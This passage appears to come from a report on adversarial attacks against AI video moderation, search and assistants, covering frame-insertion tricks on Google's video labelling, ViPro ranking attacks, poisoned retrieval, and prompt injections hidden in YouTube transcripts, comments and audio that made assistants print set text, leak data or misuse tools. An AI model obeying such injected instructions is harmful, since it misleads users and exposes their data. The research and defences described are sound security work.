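If a mistake costs $5 and a review costs $1, the platform should review any verdict with s below 0.8. At s = 0.6, accepting the verdict without review has an expected cost of $2, so a person reviews it. At s = 0.98, the expected cost is 10 cents, so the platform accepts the verdict.

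One of the tests used 1,500 short videos in twelve languages. With GPT-4o as the moderator, the method sent 13 per cent of the test cases to people, compared with 23 or 24 per cent for simpler measures of uncertainty, and lowered the estimated cost from $42 without any review to $29. The benefit varied between models, and for two of the nine the method cost more than accepting every verdict. Asking a model to reason step by step made it more confident without making its confidence more reliable, so the method leaves that reasoning out.

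Bachar and colleagues tested only ordinary moderation cases, but an attacker can aim for confident errors. The first part of the calculation by Shi and colleagues minimises −log P, where P is the probability that the guard answers "unsafe". This quantity falls from 0.69 when P is 0.5 to 0.01 when P is 0.99, so the calculation keeps raising P after the verdict has changed. The second model would then receive the signs of an easy case and might accept the false verdict. The confident explanations in the study by Mustakim and colleagues suggest that false descriptions could have the same effect.

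An attacker who wants to overload reviewers would do the opposite and make the model unsure, so that every video goes to a person.

Random checks reduce the first risk, because the attacker cannot avoid them by raising the model's confidence. If people review a random 1 per cent of confident verdicts, the chance that they check at least one of 100 attacks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The reviewers would still miss most of the attacks, but finding one could lead the platform to look for similar videos.

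### What an uploader can do in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which EUR-Lex (2026) lists as in force, lets the bystander challenge a wrongful removal. Under Article 17, the platform must give him a clear and specific statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. The duty also covers videos that a platform makes less visible or stops paying for.

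The article does not expressly require the platform to disclose a generated caption or a model's explanation. The bystander might learn that software detected violence in his clip, but not that it mistook a push for a punch. If the platform claimed the clip was illegal, he could point to the Act's preamble, which explains that an eyewitness video is not illegal merely because it shows a crime. The platform's own rules may still forbid the clip.

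Article 20 lets the uploader complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not rely on automated tools alone. Their supervision is a good safeguard against altered pixels if somebody watches the clip, but it is weaker against a false interpretation, which may also persuade a person. The uploader can also take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform or to court. People who report a video as illegal can complain too if the platform leaves it online.

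An appeal takes time, however. If a clip about a local election is restored a week after the vote, the attacker has still achieved his aim.

Article 15 requires platforms to report at least once a year how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed, and the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Small companies are generally exempt. These figures can show that a system makes many mistakes, but they would hardly reveal a targeted attack. A thousand wrongful removals caused by an attacker would make up about 0.001 per cent of the 104 million videos that TikTok removed in the EU in the first half of 2026.

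Article 34 also requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks their services pose to society, including to freedom of expression, and to analyse how deliberate manipulation of the service affects those risks. This duty seems broad enough to cover altered videos and organised false comments. To assess the risk properly, a platform would have to attack its own moderation system and measure separately how often it flags harmless videos and how often it approves harmful ones.

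## Video search and false labels

In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington made Google's Cloud Video Intelligence service label a video about animals as one about a car by inserting a photograph of an Audi for one frame every two seconds. The service names the objects and events in a video so that developers can make their own collections searchable.

In *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tried four photographs with each of three sample videos from Google's demonstration website. The table gives the label to which the service assigned the highest confidence.

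| Inserted photograph | Animal video | Google Fiber video | Jane Goodall video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Audi, 98% | Audi, 98% | Audi, 98% |
| Building | Building, 89% | Classical architecture, 95% | Classical architecture, 95% |
| Plate of food | Pasta, 99% | Noodle, 99% | Pasta, 99% |
| Laptop | Laptop, 91% | Laptop, 91% | Laptop, 91% |

The labels for the original animal video included "Wildlife" and "Zoo", but every label for the altered versions related to the photograph. The service also labels each shot separately, and changing all of those labels took one photograph per second. The researchers tested only twelve combinations, but all twelve succeeded, even though the researchers knew nothing about how the service worked. The false labels had high enough confidence scores that a developer who discarded low-confidence labels would have kept them.

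### Finding the frames that the service used

A second paper, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017), gave the explanation. The researchers first submitted the same file several times and got identical results, so the service was not choosing frames at random. They then made a one-minute video from a single picture of a building and replaced the first frame of every second with a car. All the labels related to cars. When they instead replaced any other single frame in each second, all the labels related to buildings. Videos of other lengths, frame rates and formats gave the same pattern. The service evidently labelled a video from the first frame of each second and ignored the rest.

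An attacker who inserts one photograph per second at the right moment therefore controls everything the service examines. This doesn't fully explain the first experiment. The photograph can have filled only half of the examined frames, yet the service returned no labels for the other half.

The researchers also found ways to make the change less visible. When they blended the car into the original frame at a strength of 25 per cent, the service still returned only labels for the car. Random specks on 5 per cent of the pixels in the first frame of each second produced irrelevant labels, which would be enough for someone who only wants to hide a video. The researchers also used frames from a second video, and the service then gave both videos the same labels. The guard's employer could do the same with one frame per second from footage of a real assault on a guard.

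Viewers might notice the insertions. Hosseini and colleagues argue that people need about 50 milliseconds to comprehend a picture, while a frame lasts 40 milliseconds at 25 frames a second. But they did not test viewers, and a study they cite, by Potter and colleagues (2014), is about people detecting the meaning of pictures shown for 13 milliseconds. Blending would make the inserted pictures harder to notice.

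The second paper also describes an attack on shot detection, which divides a video at its cuts so that a search can lead to a particular moment. The researchers built a simple substitute for Google's detector. For each frame t, it counts the pixels H_t(g) at every brightness level g, and it reports a cut where the counts change sharply:

Σ_g |H_t(g) − H_{t−1}(g)| > 30,000.

In the 300-by-500-pixel frames the researchers generally used, a cut therefore requires a net change in the brightness of about a tenth of the pixels. The substitute mostly found the same cuts as Google's service. The researchers then blurred the frames around each cut into one another until the total fell below the threshold, and Google's service reported the whole video as one shot. They could also create a false cut by adding 10 to every pixel value in a single frame, on a scale that runs to 255. Such errors could send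 someone searching a surveillance recording to the wrong part, or leave an important event without its own label.

Changing the soundtrack did not change the service's output. An uploader could therefore have combined harmless pictures with illegal speech, and the labels would not have reflected the speech.

Hosseini and colleagues proposed choosing frames at random as a defence. A photograph inserted in one frame out of 25 would then make up about 4 per cent of the sample. They could not change Google's software, so they simulated the defence by inserting photographs at two random positions in each second of video. The service returned mostly the original labels and no labels for the photographs.

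### The service since 2017

Marketing Dive reported in 2017 that the service was still in beta and that neither YouTube nor any other Google product used it. Quartz first stated in *Artificial intelligence used by Google to scan videos could easily be tricked* that YouTube relied on the same algorithms, then published a correction. The tests are good evidence about a commercial service available to developers, but they do not show that the trick would have worked on YouTube's search or moderation.

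SiliconANGLE's *Google launches new machine learning services for analyzing video and text content* (2017) reported that the service left beta that December. It isn't clear whether Google changed how it chose frames. Google did not answer Quartz's request for comment, and in December 2025 the newest entry in Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence release notes* was from November 2021. According to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*, support ended on 14 September 2026 and the service will shut down a year later. Google recommends that developers move to Gemini.

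By default, Gemini also takes one frame per second. If an attacker learned which frames it takes and replaced all of them, even a perfect model would receive the wrong pictures. The soundtrack might reveal the mismatch, if the model used it. Google now advises developers to start with the newer mode, in which Gemini chooses what to examine, which should make the frames harder to predict. But Gemini also accepts links to public YouTube videos, so an attacker could upload a video, submit its link and read the description.

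### Three ways to find a video

A search engine can find videos by their labels, by stored text such as captions and titles, or by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers) in a shared space. One encoder turns each video into an embedding, and another turns the query into an embedding of the same length. The engine then lists the videos whose embeddings are most similar to the query's, so it can find videos that have no labels or text.

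Suppose the employer wants his altered copy of the shop clip to rank first in a search for "customer punches guard", ahead of a video of a real assault. The scores in the table are invented.

| Search method | Real assault | Shop clip, unaltered | Shop clip, altered | What the employer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "assault" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | One frame per second |
| Words in the caption | 5.0 | 3.7 | 6.7 | One word |
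| Shared numerical space | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.98 | Many pixels, slightly |

Each label score is the service's confidence that a video shows an assault. The employer raises the shop clip's score by inserting frames from another video, the same method Hosseini and colleagues used.

Word matching usually gives more weight to rare words, because they narrow a search more. One simple weight is log₁₀(N/n), where N is the number of videos in the index and n is the number whose captions contain the word. In an index of a million videos, "punches" has a weight of 3 if it appears in 1,000 captions, "guard" has a weight of 2 if it appears in 10,000, and "customer" has a weight of about 1.7 if it appears in 20,000. In a search for these three words, the true caption, "A guard pushes a customer", scores 3.7. Changing "pushes" to "punches" raises the score to 6.7 and puts the clip ahead of "A man punches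 a guard", which scores 5. This index ignores word order, so "A customer punches a guard" would also score 6.7.

If the index includes subtitles, the employer can change the word without deceiving a captioning model, because he can type the subtitles himself.

A simplified shared space could use embeddings with only two numbers, one for violence by the customer and one for violence by the guard. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning. In this example, the query is (1, 0), the real assault is (0.9, 0.3) and the unaltered shop clip is (0.3, 0.9). The cosine similarity to the query is 0.95 for the real assault and 0.32 for the shop clip. If an adversarial perturbation moves the shop clip's embedding to (0.9, 0.2), its similarity rises to 0.98. The caption may still be correct, in which case an employee who checked it would find nothing wrong.

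### Raising a video's rank with altered pixels

In *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked the shared numerical space with a method called ViPro, which changes only the picture and does not write or alter captions. Earlier attacks on video search mostly pushed videos down the list. Moving a video up is harder, because its embedding can move away from a query in almost any direction but must move close to every query for which the video is to rank first.

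The attacker searches for the caption of his own video and collects the captions of the top 20 results. Tian and colleagues used ten of these captions to compute the change to the video and kept the other ten to test it, since real users would phrase their searches differently. For each query, the calculation minimises the penalty e^(−s), where s is the similarity between the video and the query. The slope of this penalty has a magnitude of 0.82 when s is 0.2 and 0.45 when s is 0.8, so the calculation gives the most weight to queries that the video matches poorly. Using more queries did not necessarily help, because many of the extra ones had little to do with the video.

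The tests covered three openly available search models, Singularity, DRL and Cap4Video. They used 1,000 videos from each of three public collections: MSR-VTT and ActivityNet, both taken from YouTube, and DiDeMo, taken from Flickr. Each pixel value could change by up to about 6 per cent of its range. The table shows how often a video from MSR-VTT ranked first for the test queries.

| Search model | Unaltered | Altered, full access to the model | Altered, access to the encoders only |
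|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | 4.9% | 47.8% | 8.0% |
| DRL | 4.3% | 61.2% | 42.4% |
| Cap4Video | 3.8% | 75.2% | 2.0% |

With full access, the altered videos ranked among the first five between 74 and 89 per cent of the time. Results were similar for the other two collections, which the researchers tested only with Singularity. The rate of first-place rankings rose from 4.8 to 46.7 per cent on ActivityNet and from 4.9 to 40.5 per cent on DiDeMo.

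The last column covers an attacker who knows the encoders but not the part that compares a video with a query. The attack still worked against DRL, but it made videos rank lower in Cap4Video, which uses an additional component to combine the frames. The parts a developer adds to published encoders can therefore give some protection, though how much varies greatly between designs.

In the transfer tests, the attacker knew neither the encoders nor the captions of other videos. The attacker computed the change on one model, and the researchers then searched with another, using broad subject categories as queries instead of captions.

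| Model used to compute the change | Model used for the search | First places, unaltered | First places, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRL | Cap4Video | 0.8% | 26.1% |
| Cap4Video | DRL | 1.4% | 26.1% |
| DRL | Singularity | 5.2% | 7.7% |
| Cap4Video | Singularity | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| Singularity | DRL | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Singularity | Cap4Video | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The attack transferred well only between models with similar vision encoders, as did the printed patch and the altered photographs that triggered guard models. DRL and Cap4Video have the same kind of encoder, while Singularity has a different one. The researchers used only the ten categories, out of 20, that the models handled best, so the results may not apply to harder searches.

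An altered video had to outrank 999 others, but a large platform has far more, so the best existing match for a query is likely to be closer to it and harder to outrank. The employer has one advantage, because a search for customers attacking guards is already close to what his clip shows. ViPro assumes that attackers will choose such related queries, since users would quickly notice a cooking video among sports results.

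### Compression, viewers and other ranking signals

Tian and colleagues tried two defences against an attacker with full access. JPEG compression of the frames lowered the share of first-place rankings from 75.2 to 67.8 per cent for Cap4Video and from 47.8 to 34.9 per cent for Singularity. Shuffling the frames lowered it to 55.5 and 38.4 per cent respectively. Both defences left the rates far above the original level of about 4 or 5 per cent. A platform's video compression may weaken the attack more than JPEG does, but the researchers did not test it.

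They call the changes imperceptible, but their user study doesn't establish this. They showed 43 groups of videos to 17 people who knew about adversarial attacks and asked which of three attacks was the stealthiest. ViPro won 42.7 per cent of the comparisons, and the next attack won 39.5 per cent. An attack can win such a comparison and still be visible, and the study does not report how often ordinary viewers noticed anything wrong.

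The researchers did not test YouTube or TikTok. They point out that large platforms also rank videos by transcripts, clicks and other usage data, so changing the picture has less influence there. They expect the risk to be greatest for new videos, which have no viewing history. A new video that ranks well for a few hours might gain enough views for the platform to keep recommending it after the altered pixels no longer affect its ranking. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure it.

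They suggest using more of the soundtrack in the comparison to make the attack harder. An uploader controls the sound too, but would have to make it match the altered picture.

### Poisoned collections behind question answering

Some assistants answer a question by searching a collection and giving the results to a language model. An attacker can poison such a collection by adding false material. The term can be confusing because Cao and colleagues also use "poisoning" for their attack on frame selection, which alters a single video.

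*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) describes attacks on collections of images with accompanying text. For an attack to succeed, the search must find the planted item, and the language model must then give the answer the attacker wants. The researchers compared their method with several others. One inserts false image-text pairs without further changes. Another alters an image so that its embedding resembles that of the image in the user's question. Two others add instructions for the model to the text or the image.

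The chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

P(false answer) = P(item retrieved) × P(false answer | item retrieved).

With invented values of 0.4 and 0.5 for the two conditions, the attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time. An attack that does very well on one condition can still fail because of the other.

The study covers still images, so applying it to video is an inference. If an assistant searched a shop's videos to answer "Do customers attack the guards here?", a method like ViPro might help the altered clip meet the first condition. It would not help with the second, because the assistant might still describe the push correctly. The employer would also need a false description, which would be easiest to put in the title or subtitles. He could upload several copies as well, so that most of the retrieved clips supported the same story.

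A collection of public uploads is more exposed to false labels than ByteDance's bank of past violations, where human moderators labelled the cases. The owner of such a collection could limit the damage by counting near-identical videos as one source and requiring evidence from more than one uploader.

### Errors and abuse on real search services

A deployed search service can give false descriptions without any attack. Google Lens lets people search with a picture and can show a generated summary, called an AI overview, with the results. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact used it to search with single frames from misleading videos, and published the findings in *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*. For frames of one clip, probably made with AI, the overview identified wrecked aircraft as F-82 Twin Mustangs, a type the US Air Force retired in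 1953, although the planes in the clip did not match that design.

Full Fact also searched for frames from Arma 3, a military simulation game whose footage often circulates as genuine war video. In several cases the overview presented the game footage as real and described an event that appeared to be made up. People had shared one of these clips with the false claim that it showed Israeli helicopters being shot down over Gaza.

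Full Fact does not report that anyone altered the frames to cause these documented errors. But people who search for a frame are often trying to check a claim, and a false overview may convince them that the claim is true. Someone who spreads such videos could exploit this without an adversarial perturbation, by searching for frames from several clips and posting the clip whose frame the service described most favourably.

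Using false subtitles or transcripts to raise a video's search rank is a more speculative risk. An uploader could fill a subtitle file with popular search terms, and few viewers with subtitles turned off would notice. The gain would depend on how much weight the platform gives subtitles, which outsiders usually don't know. Neither Hosseini and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues tested this, and their experiments are not evidence that uploaders do it. A platform could look for it by comparing each subtitle file with its own speech recognition output and ignoring unspoken passages when ranking videos.

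## Instructions hidden in video transcripts

An uploader can also add instructions for an AI assistant to a video's transcript. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger added a few lines to the end of the transcript of one of his own YouTube videos, with instructions for an AI assistant to print "AI Injection succeeded", introduce itself as a hacker called Genie and tell a joke. ChatGPT followed the instructions when he asked it to summarise the video. He described the test in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* on his blog, Embrace the Red.

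A ChatGPT plugin called VoxScript fetched the video's transcript and passed that text, not the video itself, to the language model GPT-4, so the model received Rehberger's lines together with the real speech. In a short post also titled *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, Simon Willison called it the first prompt injection against a ChatGPT plugin that he had seen in the wild.

An independent test gave weaker results. In *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, Tom's Hardware editor-in-chief Avram Piltch reports that ChatGPT followed the added lines in only about 20 per cent of his attempts with Rehberger's video. When it did, it usually just told a joke, and it never printed the requested sentence. Piltch also edited the transcripts of his own site's videos, which produced more jokes and some song lyrics, but he could not make ChatGPT print text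 of his choice or skip the summary. The attack failed with a second plugin.

A success rate of 20 per cent can still be useful to an attacker, because they edit the transcript once and get a new attempt whenever somebody asks for a summary. If 1,000 people ask, about 200 receive an altered summary.

Rehberger had also tried Google's assistant Bard in May 2023, but Bard could not load the transcript and made up its answers. Later that year, Google gave Bard access to YouTube and to users' email and documents. When Rehberger then asked it to summarise some of his older videos, it followed the instructions in their transcripts, according to Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard*. An edited transcript may therefore have no effect for months, then start to work once an assistant gains access to it.

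### Why the attack needs only words

The guard's employer can forge a caption by altering the picture only if he computes a change that works on an unknown model and survives compression. He can influence a summary by re-posting the shop clip with a subtitle file that ends with a plain English request to call the customer the attacker. Video compression does not alter that text. An invited subtitle editor could add the same line. Viewers would probably not notice it because, as Piltch points out, most of them never look at a transcript.

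The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the transcript as one sequence of words. It computes the probability of each word of the summary from all the text before it, and nothing in that calculation ensures that the request takes priority over the transcript. Developers can mark where the transcript begins and train the model to treat it as material to summarise, but these measures only change the probabilities, so a sentence in the transcript that looks like a request can still make the model more likely to follow it. Moderation models that receive text written by the uploader, such as ByteDance's UNIVID-Lite, have the same weakness in principle.

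Such instructions already exist on ordinary websites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and found 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. They also ran 5,200 experiments with 13 models, which followed the instructions at most 8 per cent of the time. The highest rates came from smaller models that received a page as plain text. Models complied less often when the format preserved the page's structure, which gives some indication of where each passage comes from. The survey did not cover video transcripts, but they have little structure apart from timestamps, so the plain-text results are probably the better guide.

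### From a slanted summary to leaked data

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only writes summaries can mislead its user. If the employer's line worked, someone who read the summary instead of watching the shop clip would read that a customer had attacked a guard. This is possible with video transcripts but has not been documented, and Piltch's failure to replace the summary suggests that it was difficult in 2023. The nearest evidence concerns documents. In Embrace the Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, Rehberger showed that text in one document could make Google's NotebookLM leak sales figures from another. He added that an attacker could make it insert made-up rows in its output or remove real ones.

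An assistant can also give its user a false warning. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an email containing text that the recipient could not see. The text made Google's Gemini add a security alert to its summary of the email, and the alert looked as if it came from Google.

A similar attack worked on YouTube through viewers' comments. YouTube offers channel owners an assistant called Ask Studio, which can summarise the comments on their videos. In *Leaking YouTube Creators Private Videos*, the independent bug hunter javoriuski (2026) describes leaving a comment that claimed to come from YouTube's support staff and asked the assistant to begin its summary with an important notice from YouTube, which it did. The channel owner only had to click one of YouTube's suggested prompts to trigger the attack.

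Google replied that this was not a security bug, because it required social engineering (tricking a person). javoriuski objected that the owner trusts YouTube's own assistant and may never see the comment. He then changed the comment so that the notice included a link whose address contained the title of one of the channel's videos. When the owner clicked the link, the title reached javoriuski's server. Google still did not accept it as a bug.

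Ask Studio can access private videos, so the attack might reveal an unannounced project. But the comment contained an instruction to give the title of any video on the channel, and the post does not make clear whether the leaked title belonged to a private video. The account also comes only from the person who found the weakness. YouTube has continued to develop the assistant, and users can now start a new query before it finishes the last one (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube enables simultaneous queries in Ask Studio*). An instruction in a transcript could presumably produce a similar notice in any assistant that summarises videos and displays links.

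Some assistants can leak data without the user clicking anything. In August 2024, Rehberger demonstrated this with Google AI Studio, a website where people can try Google's models on their own files. In his main example, one of several employee performance reviews contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for an analysis, the model's answer included images to be loaded from Rehberger's server, with summaries of the other employees' reviews written into the images' web addresses. The browser loaded the images automatically, which sent him the summaries. In a second demonstration, instructions shown in the frames of a video triggered a leak (Embrace the Red, *Google AI Studio*).

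Google fixed the problem within 24 hours of Rehberger publicly contacting one of its employees. AI Studio stopped loading such images and displayed their code as text. This closed one route for leaking data, but the model could still follow instructions in a video.

A hidden instruction could do more harm through an assistant that can send email or change files. Piltch lists sending emails as a possible consequence of such attacks, but his own tests produced only jokes and lyrics. Unauthorised actions remain a possibility for transcripts, though researchers have made voice assistants take such actions through altered sound.

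### Instructions shown on screen or spoken aloud

In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow instructions placed openly in a picture, a video or a recording. In the video test, they inserted a three-second screen of black text on white at the beginning, middle or end of an ordinary video. The text told the model to ignore all other instructions and print ten random characters. The user had asked an unrelated question about the video.

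The open model Qwen2-VL-7B printed the characters for 28.2 per cent of the videos, and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 15.4 per cent. Qwen2-VL-7B also answered fewer questions correctly when the text instruction was present, 25.4 per cent compared with 37.6 per cent for unaltered videos. When a synthetic voice spoke the instruction, one audio model followed it 12.6 per cent of the time and another 6.4 per cent.

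People who watch the video would notice a white screen or a strange voice, but people often ask for a summary to avoid watching. Spoken instructions can also get into a transcript that the uploader has not edited, because speech recognition transcribes whatever is said. Similarly, a faithful visual description includes on-screen text, so an instruction on a sign could reach a language model that receives only the description. Both routes are inferences that Lu and colleagues did not test.

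### Barely audible instructions

Sound can also carry an instruction that listeners are unlikely to recognise. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested this on 13 models that process sound directly, without transcribing it first. Their attacker can alter a recording but cannot see or change what the user asks about it. The attacker also needs access to the internals of the model or a closely related one.

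The researchers tried to make models misbehave in six ways: claiming that they could not hear the recording, refusing the user's request, stating false information, recommending a malicious link, taking on another identity or misusing a connected tool. They altered 15-second clips and tested each one with 100 requests that they had not used to prepare it. Average success rates ranged from 79 to 96 per cent. The attacks worked much less often on SpeechGPT, an older model, with success rates between 15 and 42 per cent for the five kinds of misbehaviour that did not involve tools.

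In the tool tests, three models could search the web, download files, read a calendar and send email. The altered sound made two of them read the user's calendar and email its entries to the attacker in 95 and 83 per cent of trials. The third, Voxtral-Mini, did so in only 59 per cent, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending. This simple safeguard works even if the model has followed the wrong instruction, provided the user reads the question.

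The researchers also attacked commercial services from Microsoft Azure and the French company Mistral AI. They computed the changes on openly available models related to those the services use. The table shows how often each misbehaviour occurred.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
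| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on another identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as the model used to prepare the attack but a different language model. Its lower rates fit the pattern of attacks on pictures, which also transfer best between models with similar encoders. An exact web address was especially hard to transfer. For all three services, Chen and colleagues used only recordings that had already worked on their own computers, so the rates would be lower for untested recordings. But an attacker could select recordings the same way before publishing them.

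The claim that the changes to the audio are imperceptible rests on acoustic measurements, not listening tests. The altered audio sounds like a recording made in a room with an echo. The measurements compared it with a version of the original that already had an echo, so they do not show whether people would notice the echo itself. Many people would probably not find an echo suspicious in an amateur video.

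The study used audio files, not videos, and did not send them through a video platform. With a single 15-second alteration, the success rate of one attack on the smallest model fell from 97 per cent in a one-minute recording to 58 per cent in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds raised it to 89 per cent. If an assistant reads only a transcript, the attacker would need a different kind of attack that makes the speech recogniser write the instruction.

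Warnings in the prompt did little to stop the hidden instructions. Asking the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request caught only 28 per cent of attacks. A detector that compared how strongly the model relied on the recording and on the user's request caught 93 per cent. It still caught 69 per cent of attacks that the researchers had adjusted to avoid it.

### How ARGUS steers a model back to the user's request

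ARGUS, the defence that Lu and colleagues developed, also works inside the model. As a model processes its input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these numbers once with the answer the user wanted and once with the answer the attacker wanted. A simple classifier could tell the two sets apart with nearly 100 per cent accuracy in most layers.

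The classifier computes a score s = w · a + b, where a is the list of activations and w and b are numbers it has learned. A positive score means that the model is following the injected instruction. ARGUS changes the activations to

a′ = a − αw, with α = max(0, (s + τ) / ‖w‖²).

Here τ is a safety margin. If s is 3, τ is 1 and ‖w‖² is 4, then α is 1 and the new score is 3 − 4 = −1, which is on the user's side by exactly the margin. If the score is already −2, α is 0 and the activations don't change. ARGUS uses a fixed strength for the first word of an answer and this formula for each later word.

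Changing the activations can also make a model worse at its task. The researchers found several independent directions that separated the two situations and searched for the combination of them that produced the most correct answers to the users' questions.

ARGUS first checks whether the input contains an injection, and steers the model only if it finds one. After steering, a last check replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the injected instruction. The table compares ARGUS with other defences. The first three columns of figures show how often the model carried out the injected instruction.

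| Defence | Images | Videos | Sound | Correct answers, videos with injection | Correct answers, ordinary videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.2% | 12.6% | 25.4% | 37.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 10.7% | 26.9% | 27.9% | 25.4% | 37.0% |
| Random noise | 7.6% | 9.6% | 0% | 18.7% | 23.3% |
| Erasing the injected text | 0% | 1.5% | not tested | 32.5% | 32.9% |
| Training the model to ignore injections | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 35.9% | 37.2% |
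| ARGUS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 37.8% | 37.6% |

The warning hardly helped with videos, and with sound it more than doubled the attacker's success rate. The researchers suspect that it drew the model's attention to the injected instruction. Erasing the text with a video-editing model took almost ten minutes per video, while ARGUS added about six thousandths of a second. ARGUS gave similar protection to three other models.

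Text that belongs in a video is harder to handle. A subtitle in a software lesson may legitimately tell the viewer to ignore the previous step. The researchers had to instruct the editing model in the text-erasing method to leave genuine subtitles alone, and the method still lowered the share of correct answers on ordinary videos from 37.6 to 32.9 per cent. They report no such loss for ARGUS, whose detector classified every test case correctly. But their injected videos all contained the same kind of white screen, which the ordinary videos lacked, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that screen. A fairer test would include both harmless screens of text and subtitles that contain genuine instructions.

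ARGUS needs access to a model's activations, so the developer of a plugin like VoxScript could not add it to a model that another company runs. The researchers tested one injected instruction at a time and assumed that the attacker could not inspect the model. They did not test instructions in a written transcript, the form that Rehberger used.

### Checks outside the model

A company can also limit the damage by checking the assistant's answer. Google says that Gemini uses Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, to detect suspicious links in a document and leave them out of its summary. The same check could stop a malicious link from a video transcript if Google already considered the site suspicious. It would not stop a summary that falsely calls the customer the attacker, because that summary needs no link.

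Comparing subtitle files with speech recognition output could protect search rankings. It would also expose lines like Rehberger's, because nobody says them in the video. An uploader could get around this check by speaking the instruction aloud.

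## Generated descriptions for blind viewers

A sighted person who doubts a summary can watch the video, but a blind person has to ask somebody or try another piece of software. Many now start with software because it answers within seconds and a human helper isn't always available.

### Tools for photos, recordings and live scenes

Be My AI is a feature of the app Be My Eyes, which also connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video call. The user takes a photo, hears a description and can ask questions about it. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 418 such exchanges by 11 blind people. A typical exchange took three turns and the longest took 21, partly because users had to retake photos or clarify vague answers.

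Other tools accept video. Microsoft's Seeing AI and the PiccyBot app can describe recorded videos. In December 2024, OpenAI added a feature to ChatGPT that answers spoken questions about what a phone's camera is showing. The table is based mainly on the overview of tools available in 2025 in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025).

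| Tool | What it describes | Who or what describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Be My AI | Photos | A model |
| Seeing AI, PiccyBot | Photos and recorded videos | A model |
| ChatGPT with live video | The phone's camera picture | A model |
| YouDescribe | YouTube videos | Volunteers, who may start from a model's draft |
| Be My Eyes, Aira | The phone's camera picture | A sighted volunteer or a paid interpreter |

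*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 86 blind and low-vision people who used AI to describe pictures. Of these, 77 per cent used Be My AI to identify products, 70 per cent used Seeing AI and 38 per cent used ChatGPT. About half used descriptions built into their screen reader, the program that reads a device's text aloud.

Several of these tools depend on the same few models. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o powered Be My AI, and a version of Google's Gemini powered the Android screen reader TalkBack (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025, *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*). An attacker who learns to mislead one of these models might therefore mislead the users of more than one app.

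### Legal pressure in the United States

Rules adopted in 2024 under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act require state and local governments' websites and apps to meet Levels A and AA of W3C's accessibility guidelines. Level AA calls for audio description of recorded video. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives governments serving 50,000 people or more until 26 April 2027 to comply, a year longer than before. Smaller ones and special districts have until 26 April 2028. Oglesby's *DOJ Extends ADA Digital Accessibility Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments* (2026) notes that the requirements themselves have not changed. They might still change, because the department has signalled a further review, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of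 the ADA* (2026).

A government can meet the requirement with descriptions written by people, but in one study, trained describers needed three to four minutes for each minute of video. At that rate, a city with 100 hours of recordings would need 300 to 400 hours of work, so many governments will presumably consider software. Residents may trust a description on an official website more than one from an unknown volunteer, which would make an error there more harmful.

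### How blind people judge descriptions

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) found that six blind or visually impaired people placed a lot of trust in automatic captions. When a caption didn't fit the rest of a post, they tended to imagine details that would explain the mismatch. The study was small and used much older captioning software, but this habit would help an attacker, because a listener who explains away a contradiction has no reason to check the caption.

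People know more about AI errors than they used to, but still find them hard to detect. Explanations for sighted people are often heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a model. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) points out that these are of little use to somebody who can't see the picture.

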